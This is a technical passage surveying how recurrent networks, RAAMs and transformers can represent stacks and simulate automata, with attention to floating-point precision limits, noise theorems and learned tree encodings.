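Separate images can still be arbitrarily close. In the two-symbol code, a 1 on top of ten 2s is the point (1/2 + 1/4096, 1/2 − 1/4096), and a 2 on top of ten 1s is the same point with the coordinates swapped. Units that jump from 0 to 1 exactly at 1/2 can distinguish these points, and Tabor's network uses such units to read the stack. A unit with a fixed slope would fail for the same reason that Siegelmann and Sontag rejected ordinary binary. Changing the push to x/3 + 2eₙ/3 would open a gap between the images, like the one in their base-4 code.

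### A nested string on the Sierpinski triangle

Tabor's main example is a language built from the phrase abcd, in which another complete phrase may follow any letter. A machine has to remember how far it has got in each unfinished phrase. It can do this with a stack of the letters A, B and C, where B, for example, stands for a phrase that has reached its b. Since there are only three stack symbols, Tabor represents each stack as a point in two dimensions. These points lie on the Sierpinski triangle, which is made of three half-size copies of itself.

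The four input letters have these effects on the point (z₁, z₂), which starts at (1/2, 1/2):

| Letter | Allowed when | New point | Effect on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | always | (z₁/2 + 1/2, z₂/2) | push A |
| b | the top is A | (z₁ − 1/2, z₂) | change A to B |
| c | the top is B | (z₁, z₂ + 1/2) | change B to C |
| d | the top is C | (2z₁, 2z₂ − 1) | pop C |

The string abcaabcdbcdd contains an abcd inside another abcd, which is itself inside a third:

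| Letter read | Point afterwards | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|
| a | (3/4, 1/4) | A |
| b | (1/4, 1/4) | B |
| c | (1/4, 3/4) | C |
| a | (5/8, 3/8) | A C |
| a | (13/16, 3/16) | A A C |
| b | (5/16, 3/16) | B A C |
| c | (5/16, 11/16) | C A C |
| d | (5/8, 3/8) | A C |
| b | (1/8, 3/8) | B C |
| c | (1/8, 7/8) | C C |
| d | (1/4, 3/4) | C |
| d | (1/2, 1/2) | empty |

The innermost phrase starts from (5/8, 3/8) and returns there, so it leaves no trace, and the middle phrase continues with its b. A d at that point would be an error, which the machine would detect at once because the top symbol is A. (Tabor's full grammar also allows an a in place of a c. The machine then has to guess which role an a is playing.)

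In the network version, two linear units hold z₁ and z₂. Each has three self-connections, with weights 1/2, 1 and 2, and the input letter opens one of them through a gate. Tabor notes that the trajectories resemble those Jeffrey Elman found in a trained simple recurrent network, where phrases of the same type followed paths of similar shape, slightly displaced according to their depth. He does not test whether Elman's network used the displacement to return to the outer phrase.

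### Brackets in standard recurrent networks

In Moore's definition each symbol has its own map, and Tabor's network uses gates to achieve this. A simple recurrent network has no gates, and the weights between its units stay fixed whatever the input symbol. The symbol can only add a constant to each unit, so a single unit cannot multiply its value by 1/5 for one symbol and by 5 for another.

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, store the stack in two units, one of which holds the stack value while the other is 0. For two types of bracket, they use base 5 with the digits 2 and 4. Both units receive s, the sum of their previous values. One computes the result of a push, (s + digit)/5, and the other computes the result of a pop, 5s − digit. The input symbol also adds −5 to the unit that is not needed, and since each unit computes max(0, z), that unit outputs 0.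 For the string [()], the stack value is 0.8 and then 0.56 in the push unit, then 0.8 and finally 0 in the pop unit. With n types of bracket, the base is 2n + 1, and two units still suffice.

Two is also the minimum in a related model. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) considers networks that use Siegelmann and Sontag's clamped linear function but allow only a few units to take fractional values. Networks with one such unit recognize no deterministic context-free languages except the regular ones, even with real weights, while two such units with rational weights are enough to recognize every deterministic context-free language.

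Four more units in Korsky and Berwick's network serve the same purpose as Moore's variable y. When a closing bracket does not match the leading digit, one unit becomes positive if the digit is too small, and another if it is too large. The other two add up these signals so that a mistake is never lost. The output is the sum of all six units, which is 0 exactly when the string belongs to the language and is 55 for the string [)(], for example.

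From this they conclude that such networks are at least as powerful as pushdown automata, which is true only if each input symbol already shows which bracket it stands for. They rely on Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that every context-free language can be obtained by intersecting a Dyck language with a regular language and then relabeling the symbols. Their network reads the brackets, and recovering these from the original string can require guessing. For each input symbol, the network applies a deterministic piecewise-linear map in a fixed number of dimensions, so by Moore's theorem about lists of words, it cannot recognize some context-free languages from the original strings.

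Korsky and Berwick also treat the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a widely used design in which each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a proposed one. A pop must multiply the old value by more than 1, which neither part of the average can do. They therefore shrink the whole code at every step, more for a push than for a pop, and use a separate unit to track the common scale. Dividing the code by this scale recovers the stack.

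In Korsky and Berwick's example with two types of bracket, every symbol divides the scale by 3,125, so a 32-bit number would reach zero after about a dozen symbols, however shallow the nesting. The construction also needs infinite weights to keep a record of mistakes, and an output function that divides one unit by another. They concede that they "cheated" a little here. They believe finite weights would be enough but don't know how to prove it.

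### When a pop does not exactly undo a push

All these codes rely on a pop that inverts a push exactly. Tabor studies a counter for aⁿbⁿ, which he writes as lⁿrⁿ, when the inverse is slightly wrong. The machine starts at 1, multiplies its value by m_L for every l and by m_R for every r, and accepts as soon as the r's have brought the value back to 1 or more. A second coordinate records that the r's have begun, after which no l is allowed.

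The machine accepts lⁿrᵏ, where k is the smallest whole number for which m_Lⁿ · m_Rᵏ ≥ 1. This k is qn rounded up, where q = −log m_L / log m_R.

| m_L | m_R | q | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | context-free, with two grammar rules |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2 | context-free, with two grammar rules |
| 1/4 | about 3.17 | 1.2 | context-free, with seven grammar rules |
| 1/2 | 17/8 | about 0.92, irrational | not context-free |

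Tabor proves that the language is not context-free when q is irrational. In a context-free language, every sufficiently long string contains two pieces that one can repeat together any number of times without leaving the language. Each repetition would add a fixed number of l's and a fixed number of r's, and the ratio of these numbers would have to equal q. This is impossible because a ratio of two whole numbers cannot be irrational.

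Yet the machine with m_R = 17/8 accepts lⁿrⁿ for every n up to 12. It first goes wrong at n = 13, where it accepts 12 r's instead of 13. If l and r are equally likely wherever both are possible, only one string in 4,096 has 13 or more l's, so two languages from different classes can be almost indistinguishable in practice.

Tabor's illustration of this point is mistaken. With q = 1.01, the machine already requires an extra r at n = 1, because 1.01 rounded up is 2, but he states that the language differs from lⁿrⁿ only in very long strings. With q = 0.99, the first difference comes at n = 100. The asymmetry arises because the machine accepts at exactly 1. Pollack's bracket counter, which Tabor describes in the same paper, has its threshold at 0.75 and would tolerate small errors in both directions.

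In 2009 Tabor extended the classification of parameters to all pairs of linear maps with positive slopes on the interval from 0 to 1, where a string is allowed if no step leaves the interval. When one map expands and the other contracts, and one slope is a rational power of the other, every start value above 0 again gives a context-free language. If the power is irrational, uncountably many start values give languages that no Turing machine can generate.

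The argument matters for learning because training works by small adjustments, and it is hard to say what a small adjustment to a set of grammar rules would be. In the space of m_L and m_R, neighboring machines generate similar strings with similar frequencies. Tabor suggests that gradient descent could therefore search this space for the best machine. He ran no such search in this paper, and an earlier report, Tabor (1998), *Dynamical Automata*, states that it does not address learning at all. (He later trained networks of this kind.)

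The similarity of neighboring languages both helps and hinders a learner. Every q above 11/12 and up to 1 gives the right answers for n up to 12, so examples in that range cannot distinguish q = 1 from the others. Even successful training will probably end near the context-free machine rather than exactly on it. A smooth neighborhood around the solution also does not show that training from random weights would reach that neighborhood.

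The example is also only a counter, so it has to track only one number. Its pop can be 6% too strong without causing an error before n = 13. In the decimal stack code, a single pop that was 1% too weak corrupted the second remaining symbol.

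## How deep a stack fits in finite precision, and what noise does to it

Siegelmann and Sontag, Moore, and Tabor all assume that a unit keeps every digit of its value. But a computer keeps a fixed number of digits, and a physical device adds noise. Both limit how many symbols an analog stack can hold. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a base-4 stack holds only 12.

### Bits per level

A push in base b moves each stored digit one place to the right, so every level of the stack takes up log₂ b binary digits. Computers usually store a real number in floating point, as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a significand that holds the leading binary digits. The significand has 24 bits in the common 32-bit format (float32), 53 in the 64-bit format (float64), and 8 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for large networks. Dividing these figures by log₂ b gives the depth:

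| Code | Bits per level | bfloat16 | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 4, two symbols | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Base 10, nine symbols | 3.3 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Base 40, two symbols | 5.3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Base 301, Moore's code for 100 symbols | 8.2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The figures for base 4 are exact. The digits 1 and 3 are 01 and 11 in binary, and dividing by 4 changes only the exponent, so there is no rounding error until the significand is full. The other bases are not powers of two, so rounding changes most of their values from the first push, and their figures are estimates.

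The thirteenth push fails differently for 0s and 1s. In float32, a stack of twelve 0s is stored exactly as (1 − 4⁻¹²)/3. Pushing another 0 should add 4⁻¹³, but that is half the distance to the next float32 number, and the standard rounding rule drops it. All longer stacks of 0s therefore have the same value as twelve. A stack of thirteen 1s should be 1 − 4⁻¹³, which rounds to 1. A pop then computes 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, so the network can pop forever without emptying the stack.

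Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that float32 has room for roughly 15 pushes of a 0 in this code. The correct figure is 12. Their estimate is close to 32 divided by 2, but 8 of the 32 bits hold the exponent.

More units allow a deeper stack if the encoding is split among them. Tabor's code, which uses one unit for each symbol, holds 23 levels in float32, even with 100 symbols.

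### Why a count lasts longer

The halving counter from the background section has the value 2⁻ⁿ after n a's. This number has a single significant binary digit, so only the exponent changes as n grows. The smallest positive number in float32 is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the counter is exact up to n = 149. Some hardware replaces numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero, which lowers the limit to 126. The exponent in bfloat16 is the same size, so the counter can also pass 100 in that format, even though it has room for only four levels of a stack.

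This works only because the halving map has its fixed point, the value it leaves unchanged, at zero. Suppose instead that each a moves the unit halfway from its current value toward 1/2. Starting from 1, it reaches 1/2 + 2^−(n+1) after n a's. The significand must now hold both the leading 1/2 and the small remainder. In float32 the remainder is lost at n = 24, and every larger count is also stored as 1/2. With a weaker contraction, where each a multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.8, each count uses a third of a bit, so about 70 fit.

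A sigmoid unit never outputs 0, so it can't have a fixed point at 0. A stack code also needs a different push for each symbol, and at most one of these pushes can have its fixed point at 0. In the base-4 code neither does, since pushing 0 has its fixed point at 1/3 and pushing 1 has its fixed point at 1.

Counting by addition is cheaper than either kind of contraction, since a count of n needs only about log₂ n bits. Weiss and colleagues show that this separates network designs that people had treated as near equivalents. They consider networks that have finite precision and read one symbol per step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has memory cells that follow the rule

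c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · c̃(t)

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed value c̃ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1 and c̃ at 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down, and nothing bounds its value. A network of ReLU units can count as well, using one unit for the increases and another for the decreases. GRUs and simple networks with tanh units keep every value between −1 and 1, so they can only count in ever smaller steps. Weiss and colleagues conclude that finite precision leaves them finite-state.

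Weiss and colleagues call the LSTM's counting unbounded, but in float32, adding 1 to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 changes nothing. That limit is still far beyond most inputs, while a contracting counter may fail within a few dozen symbols. The LSTM's gates also only have to be near their extremes, which Weiss and colleagues expect training to reach and maintain more easily than the precise intermediate values a digit-shift code needs. But counters cannot replace a digit-shift code. Weiss and colleagues note that a machine with any fixed number of counters, reading one symbol per step, cannot recognize the mirror language, even with a marker in the middle.

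### How errors grow

A push in base b divides any existing error by b, and a pop multiplies it by b. In the base-4 code, the gap between stacks with 0 on top and stacks with 1 on top runs from 1/2 to 3/4. A threshold at the midpoint, 5/8, therefore tolerates an error of up to 1/8. Reading the symbol k levels below the top takes k pops, which turn an error of η into 4ᵏη, so each additional level requires the initial error to be four times smaller. If η is one thousandth, the network can recover the symbol three levels down but not the next. If η is one millionth, it can recover symbols up to eight levels down.

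Errors can also accumulate when the stack stays shallow. If every operation adds an error of up to η, a push followed by a pop leaves the existing error unchanged and adds up to 5η. In a long string ()()… inside an outer bracket, the depth never exceeds two, but the errors add up. With η at one millionth, they could reach 1/8 after 25,000 pairs if they all had the same sign. If the depth has a limit, a network can prevent this by moving its value back to the nearest valid code after each step, because there are then finitely many valid codes with known distances between them.

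Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, ran into these limits when he implemented Siegelmann and Sontag's network in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. His package computes the network's weights from a machine's rule table, without training. His example machine checks whether brackets are balanced, using one stack for the unread input and another for the open brackets.

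One version uses four layers for each step of the machine. The layers read the state and the tops of the stacks, detect which rule applies, carry it out, and assemble the new hidden state. This version uses the base-4 code in float32, and Bates describes it as stable for typical inputs. By the bit count, each stack can hold at most 12 symbols. The whole input starts on one stack, so this limits the length of the string, however shallow its nesting.

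The other version needs only one layer per step and stays closer to the original real-time construction. Its base is 10p² for p stacks, or 40 for two stacks, so it uses 5.3 bits to store a symbol that carries one bit. Bates stores the stack in float64 and estimates the error after k pops as 40ᵏ · 2⁻⁵³. That is about 0.03 after nine pops and more than 1 after ten, so he counts nine pops as reliable, which is enough for a string of eight brackets. Elsewhere he says that the network degrades after about eight pops. Both figures are rough because the formula includes only one rounding error, although every operation adds another.

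### Theorems about noise

Three sets of results from 1996 to 1999 established what happens to recurrent networks when noise disturbs the hidden state at every step. They make different assumptions about the noise and allow different error rates.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, concluded that networks that must always be right despite small, bounded noise in their units can do only what finite-state machines can do. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, acknowledged that the original proof was technically incorrect and gave a new proof of the same conclusion.

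If some continuation makes one string grammatical and another ungrammatical, the network has to treat the two strings differently. If noise could take both to the same hidden state, the network would be wrong about one of them. Each situation that the network has to distinguish therefore needs its own region of the state space, and noise gives this region a minimum size. According to the textbook page *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, Casey showed that these regions are disjoint closed sets with an interior, so none of them is a single point. A bounded state space has room for only finitely many regions of a given minimum size, so the network can distinguish only finitely many situations.

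For example, take one unit with values between 0 and 1 and noise that moves it by up to 0.001 in either direction. Each possible stack then needs an interval at least 0.002 wide, so the unit can distinguish at most 500 stacks. There are 255 two-symbol stacks of depth 7 or less and 511 of depth 8 or less, so no code could represent every stack up to depth 8 in this unit.

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, allow the network to make errors, but it must accept each string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ε and each string outside it with probability at most 1/2 − ε, with the same ε for strings of every length. Even under this weaker requirement, arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce the network to a finite-state machine. Networks can still recognize every regular language if the noise stays within a small enough bound.

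Gaussian noise has no such bound. Very large disturbances are rare, but they can happen at any step. *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (Maass and Sontag, 1999) proves that networks with this kind of noise cannot recognize every regular language. They can recognize a language only if it consists of a finite set of strings together with all strings that end in one of finitely many ways. The strings that end with 0 form such a language, but the strings that begin with 0 do not, even though a finite-state machine needs only three states to recognize them.

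The proof uses the fact that noise can move any hidden state to any region. So there is a constant c > 0 such that at each step, with probability c, the network draws its next state from a distribution that does not depend on the previous state. The influence of events r steps back is therefore at most proportional to (1 − c)ʳ. Once (1 − c)ʳ is below 2ε, two strings with the same last r symbols have acceptance probabilities less than 2ε apart, so the network cannot accept one and reject the other.

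This argument covers any way of computing the next state, any fixed number of updates per symbol and any weights. Maass and Sontag even let the network's designer choose the parameters of the Gaussian noise. But they assume that the hidden state stays within a bounded region. This assumption holds for networks of sigmoid or tanh units but not for ReLU units or the LSTM's counters, which have no upper limit.

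These theorems are about strings of unlimited length, and they can matter only for extremely long ones. If a single unit's total input, before noise, ranges over an interval of length 1, ε is 1/4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then c is about 0.0000006 and the theorems guarantee forgetting only after about 1.2 million steps. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the number of steps has more than 500 digits. At these noise levels, a unit that switches between two well-separated values can store one bit for a very long time.

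A digit-shift code fails much sooner. A base-4 reader tolerates errors up to 1/8, so an error of 0.1 is close to that tolerance, and one pop raises it to 0.4. In practice, the stack's depth is limited because each pop multiplies the error. The theorems imply that no code in a bounded hidden state can remove the depth limit entirely.

### Is unbounded precision a fair assumption?

Many researchers regard these constructions as irrelevant to real networks because no device has unbounded precision. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) objects that a tape stored in single neurons soon exceeds hardware limits. *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020) calls such representations unnatural because the tape's size depends on floating-point precision. Weiss and colleagues add that the constructions read the whole input before computing, which networks for language do not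 do.

Of these two assumptions, precision matters more. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* notes that recurrent networks go from the bottom of the hierarchy of languages to the top when they get both unlimited precision and unlimited time between symbols. Unlimited time would not help a network with finite precision, because it would still have finitely many states. Unlimited precision helps even without extra time, since Moore's recognizers take only one step per symbol and still recognize every deterministic context-free language.

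One reply is that a Turing machine is just as unphysical, because no computer has an endless tape. *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) also distinguishes unbounded precision from infinite precision. The tape has a finite number of symbols at any moment, so the unit that holds it needs only a finite number of digits.

The comparison with a Turing machine's tape works for software that stores fractions exactly. Each level of a base-4 stack then takes two more bits, just as each cell of a tape takes a fixed amount of memory. The time required still differs, because a push or pop rewrites the whole number while a Turing machine changes one cell. The comparison fails for a unit with a fixed format or a physical voltage, because the unit must become four times more accurate with each added level, whereas a longer tape only needs more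 cells of the same accuracy. At 12 levels, the unit must be accurate to about one part in 17 million.

A Turing machine would be finite-state too if its memory could not grow. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that the neural Turing machine, a network with a separate bank of memory cells, is no more powerful than a finite-state machine at finite precision, because its tape does not grow with the input.

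Another reply is that real tasks may need only a moderate stack depth. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* observes that the precision its base-4 network needs depends mainly on stack depth. A network with fixed precision can therefore process strings of any length if their nesting stays within a limit. The paper cites psychology research that attributes the shallow nesting in ordinary language to the limits of human memory.

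This reply holds for float32 but fails for bfloat16 when the stack has two symbols and a depth of 10. A larger alphabet takes more bits per level. For the 100,000 types of bracket that Hewitt and colleagues consider, a base-200,000 code with gaps takes 17.6 bits per level, so one level fits in float32 and three barely fit in float64.

A stack of bounded depth is a finite-state memory, and the advantage of an analog code is compactness. A finite-state machine that tracks two types of bracket up to depth 12 has 8,192 states, including one for rejected strings. Korsky and Berwick prove that simple networks with finite precision recognize exactly the regular languages. Their general method uses one unit for each pair of state and input symbol, which comes to 32,768 units for this machine, while a stack code stores the same brackets in one number.

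Hewitt and colleagues' network is also compact, but it gives each level of the stack its own units. The two encodings need a number of bits of the same order, but each unit in Hewitt and colleagues' network has to represent only a few distinct values. Shallow nesting therefore makes the analog code possible but gives it no advantage over separate units.

### Constructions that avoid growing precision

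Several later constructions are as powerful as a pushdown automaton or a Turing machine with fixed or nearly fixed precision, but in each of them something other than precision grows with the computation.

Chung and Siegelmann start with an improved version of the original network that uses 40 units to simulate a universal Turing machine. It encodes four tape symbols in base 8, which takes three bits per cell, so float32 would hold about eight cells on either side of the head. They then attach two growing memory modules. Each module is a stack of units, and each unit holds up to p tape symbols in the same fractal code, where p is small enough for the available precision. The network pushes a block of symbols onto a module when the part of the tape inside the network reaches p symbols, and pops a block when that part runs out. With these modules, a network of 54 fixed-precision units can simulate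 any Turing machine.

Chung and Siegelmann's design replaces one very precise unit with as many ordinary ones as the tape requires. But the modules are already stacks, with built-in push and pop operations and an unlimited supply of units. The result shows how a network of fixed precision can control an unbounded stack, but not how the network's own hidden state could hold one. Chung and Siegelmann also do not require the modules to be differentiable, which training by gradient descent needs.

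Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, define a stack that is differentiable and also corrects its own errors. Each level i has a vector Kᵢ with one component for each stack symbol, ideally 1 for the stored symbol and 0 for the others. The top level is K₀. At every step, each level below the top becomes

Kᵢ → h(p₊ · Kᵢ₋₁ + p₋ · Kᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p₊ − p₋) · Kᵢ − 1/2), with h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−Hx))

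If p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0, every level takes the contents of the level above, which is a push. If p₋ is 1 and p₊ is 0, everything moves up by one level, which is a pop. Values in between mix these operations, so training can adjust the values gradually.

The steep function h restores values to nearly 0 or 1. With H = 20, a component that has slipped from 1 to 0.95 becomes 0.9999 at the next step. In the base-4 code, a pop would increase the same error from 0.05 to 0.2. Stogin and colleagues prove that if H is large enough, the network stays within a chosen small distance of the ideal pushdown automaton for strings of any length. The proof covers the small deviations that the network itself produces, but not unbounded random noise. However, this stack stores every level at the same scale and needs more units as it gets deeper, so the theorem provides no support for fractal codes.

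Transformers avoid the problem differently, by keeping a vector for every earlier position in the sequence instead of a hidden state of fixed size. They retrieve information from these vectors by attention, a weighted average that favors the vectors that best match a query. To simulate a Turing machine, a transformer uses the sequence as the tape. It generates one new vector per step, which records the machine's state, the position of the head and the symbol written. It reads a cell by looking up the last step that wrote there.

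*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that a transformer with a bounded number of units and parameters can simulate any Turing machine without an external memory. As Bates explains, the transformer's attention averages over positions that match equally well, which produces fractions like 1/t after t steps. The precision therefore has to grow, but only with the logarithm of t. A million steps require on the order of 20 bits, while a million tape cells in Siegelmann and Sontag's code require two million bits.

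Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) avoid these fractions by writing each position in binary, with one digit per component. Bates's package also includes their network. For a bracket machine limited to 100 steps, the network uses vectors of 59 components, with 7 binary digits for each position, and is exact in float32. A machine that may run for longer needs wider vectors, so no single network of this type covers every length.

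Bates gives the requirements of these and several other constructions, including one each by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), and Li and Wang (2025). In the table, t is the number of steps the simulated machine takes and s is the number of tape cells it uses. For the transformers, the stored sequence also grows.

| Construction | Precision of each number | What else grows |
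|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | proportional to s | nothing |
| Chung and Siegelmann, with modules | fixed | number of stored units, with s |
| Pérez and colleagues | log t | sequence, by one vector per step |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | sequence, by one vector per step |
| Wei, Chen and Ma | fixed | sequence, and vector size with log t |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | fixed | sequence, and vector size with log t |
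| Li and Wang | fixed | window of stored symbols, with s |

Li and Wang's transformer has a fixed number of parameters, each of fixed precision, and still simulates any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. It imitates a Post machine, a finite-state machine that has a queue instead of a tape. Symbols enter a queue at one end and leave at the other, so the machine may have to cycle through the entire queue to reach the one it needs. For each step of the Turing machine, the transformer generates up to about as many symbols as the tape has cells. With a tape of 1,000 cells, it may need about 1,000 symbols to do what Siegelmann and Sontag's network does in one update.

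## Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory: learning to be a stack

In every encoding described so far, a designer specified how to push and pop. Jordan Pollack, whose 1987 neuring machine also stored a stack as a fraction, then asked whether a network could learn both operations from examples. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory* (Pollack, 1988) describes a design for doing this, usually called a RAAM.

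Pollack was looking for a compromise between two known codes. A shift register gives every stored bit its own unit, so it needs L·N units for N items of L bits each. A fractional code needs only L units, but each of them must hold N bits. Because any particular program produces only some of the possible stacks, Pollack expected that training could find a code with more than L units but fewer than L·N, where each unit holds fewer than N bits.

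### Training on codes that keep changing

A vector of M values represents the stack. To push an item, the compressor network takes the item's L bits and the old stack's M values and computes the new stack's M values. To pop, the reconstructor network takes the stack's M values and computes L values for the top item and M values for the stack below it. Each network is a single layer of sigmoid units. A fixed vector represents the empty stack.

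Joined end to end, the two form a network with L + M inputs, M hidden units and L + M outputs, and its task is to reproduce its own input. Pollack trained it by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributes to the error. Networks that squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer already existed, but Pollack fed the middle layer's values back in as part of later inputs. For a stack with C on top, then B, then A, the training examples are:

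| Input | Hidden units | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| A and the empty stack | R(A) | A and the empty stack |
| B and R(A) | R(BA) | B and R(A) |
| C and R(BA) | R(CBA) | C and R(BA) |

R(A) and R(BA) change whenever the weights change, so the training examples change too. Pollack therefore kept the learning rate low. He argued, without a formal proof, that the codes settle from the bottom of the stack upward. The first row contains only fixed vectors, so R(A) can settle first, then R(BA), and so on.

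The examples involve many pushes in a row but only single pops. To recover A from R(BA), the reconstructor has to pop once, which yields an approximate R(A), and then pop that approximation. Pollack trained until every unit of a reconstructed stack was within 0.05 of its target, while the bits of an item only had to be within 0.2. He assumed that a code this close to the original would decode almost as well. He added that deeper stacks must need a tighter tolerance but did not work out how much tighter.

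In the base-4 code, an error of 0.05 would grow beyond the reader's tolerance after one more pop. A learned code could avoid this if its pops did not magnify errors.

### From stacks to trees

A stack is a lopsided tree in which the top item, C, is joined to the rest of the stack, which is B joined to the rest, and so on. If items and codes have the same width, K units, the compressor can also join two subtrees. A network with 2K inputs, K hidden units and 2K outputs can then store binary trees. To encode (E (F G)), it compresses F and G into a vector a, then compresses E and a into a vector b. To decode b, it reconstructs E and a, then reconstructs F and G from a. The version restricted to stacks or lists is called a sequential RAAM.

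Decoding needs a rule for when to stop. E is a finished symbol, called a terminal, while *a* still has parts, but both are vectors of K numbers. In Pollack's terminal test, which separates the two kinds, a vector counts as a terminal if all its values are close to 0 or 1.

### Pollack's experiments

Pollack briefly reports three experiments with sequences. In one, a network with 21 inputs, 12 hidden units and 21 outputs (21-12-21) learned to be the stack for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In another, a 15-10-15 network stored common words as sequences of 5-bit letters. Ten hidden units holding one bit each can store only two letters, so the network must have encoded longer words more compactly than a shift register would.

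In the third experiment, a 4-3-4 network learned all eight stacks of three bits. Pollack identified the code it developed as a shift register. This was the only one of the three tasks in which every possible stack occurred, and training produced the code he had hoped to improve on. However, the network had three hidden units for three bits, so a more compact code was unnecessary.

For trees, Pollack trained a 20-10-20 network on seven parsed phrases such as ((D N) (V (D (A N)))), where D is a determiner, N a noun, V a verb and A an adjective. The network learned all 15 structures, counting both the seven trees and the phrases inside them. Its codes for phrases of the same type were similar, although he did not label the types in training.

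To find out what else the network could store, Pollack started with the five word classes and tried every pair. He added any pair that survived compression and reconstruction to the pool, then repeated the procedure with the larger pool. In *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, Pollack reports 32 new trees. In *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*, Voegtlin and Dominey (2005) list 31 from his longer paper of 1990, 12 of them ungrammatical. The ungrammatical trees don't count against the network as a memory, because a stack should hold any contents. But 31 is very few for a network of this size. At a tolerance of 0.05, each unit can distinguish about ten values, so ten units can distinguish about ten billion codes, and lack of room does not explain the small total.

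A larger 48-16-48 network stored trees with three branches that represented sentences such as "Pat knew John loved Mary". The training set had 14 structures, including four of the 16 propositions of the form (LOVED X Y), where X and Y are John, Mary, Pat or man. After training, the network could represent all 16. Pollack then trained a second network on 12 of the 16 cases to turn the code for (LOVED X Y) directly into the code for (LOVED Y X), and it was right on the other four.

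Pollack was responding with these results to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not represent structures composed of reusable parts. They thought such structures explained why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Pollack thought he had settled whether networks could represent these structures, but that it was still open whether they could generalize systematically.

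Part of the generalization came from Pollack's choice of word codes. He gave each word a 16-bit vector with certain bits reserved for its class, so the codes for the four names for people were similar before training. Voegtlin and Dominey repeated the test with neutral codes, in which every word is equally far from every other. A standard RAAM then represented only half of the 16 propositions.

### A fractal code for trees that nobody trained

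Pollack also considered how an ideal RAAM with unlimited precision could store a whole tree in one number between 0 and 1. The compressor could alternate the binary digits of the left and right subtrees' codes, so that 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.100111. The reconstructor would recover the two codes by taking every other digit. A graph of this function has detail at every scale, and Pollack concluded that the codes of a RAAM must become self-similar in the limit. His working hypothesis was that units with fractal or chaotic activation functions would give networks unlimited capacity, but he did not train a network of this kind.

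Alternating the digits of the top item with those of the rest of the stack would make a poor stack, because half the digits go to the top item even if it could be stored in fewer. The first digits of the top four items are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The position doubles with each further item, so the 24 significant bits of float32 reach only the fifth item. A digit-shift code uses a fixed number of digits for each level, because it treats the item and the rest of the stack differently.

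### Digital codes fixed in advance

In *Two Layer Digital RAAM*, Blair (1995) replaced continuous codes with vectors whose components are each +1 or −1. A threshold restores these values after every step, so rounding errors can't build up as trees get deeper. He also added a hidden layer to both the compressor and the reconstructor.

Training such a network from random codes often gives two trees the same vector. Blair therefore chose the codes before training. He gave the root of each tree a random vector and obtained the codes of its two parts by shuffling the vector's components and flipping some of their signs, with one fixed shuffle for left parts and another for right parts. He repeated this down to the single words. If a phrase or word occurred in several places, he averaged its vectors and rounded each component to +1 or −1. If two phrases got the same code, he started again. With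 the codes fixed, he could train the compressor and reconstructor separately.

| Structures stored | Units per code | Connections per structure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 58.2 |
| 45 | 12 | 33.9 |
| 169 | 16 | 18.9 |
| 307 | 17 | 13.7 |

The first row is Pollack's set of seven phrases, and the last is a set of 37 parse trees with an average depth of 8.4. The trained networks could not store any tree outside their data sets. Blair suggests that this limitation results from assigning the codes in advance. Digital RAAM is thus a reliable lookup table with compact storage. It also could not be an analog stack, because 17 units with two values each have only 131,072 states.

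### Linear units

Voegtlin and Dominey kept learned codes but removed the sigmoid. If l and r are the codes of the two parts, the code of the whole is w = Al + Br, where A and B are weight matrices. The reconstructor applies the transposed matrices to w. They used Oja's rule instead of backpropagation. It finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most and discards the rest. Their terminal test accepts a word if the distance between its vector and the decoded vector is below a threshold θ.

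They compared this network with a standard RAAM of the same size, 20-10-20, choosing the best θ for each. The counts are of all the trees that each network could store:

| Training set | Standard RAAM | Linear RAAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pollack's 7 phrases | 122 | 1,989 |
| 14 phrases | 160 | 15,988 |

The 14 phrases all had six words and a depth of at most 5, but the linear network could store trees with up to 46 words and a depth of up to 10. It also represented all 16 LOVED propositions with neutral word codes.

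The gain comes from adding and subtracting what the network has already learned. With 12 units, it stored Pollack's 15 structures almost exactly, because three of them are combinations of the others. For example, with P for preposition,

(P (D (A N))) = (P (D N)) + (V (D (A N))) − (V (D N))

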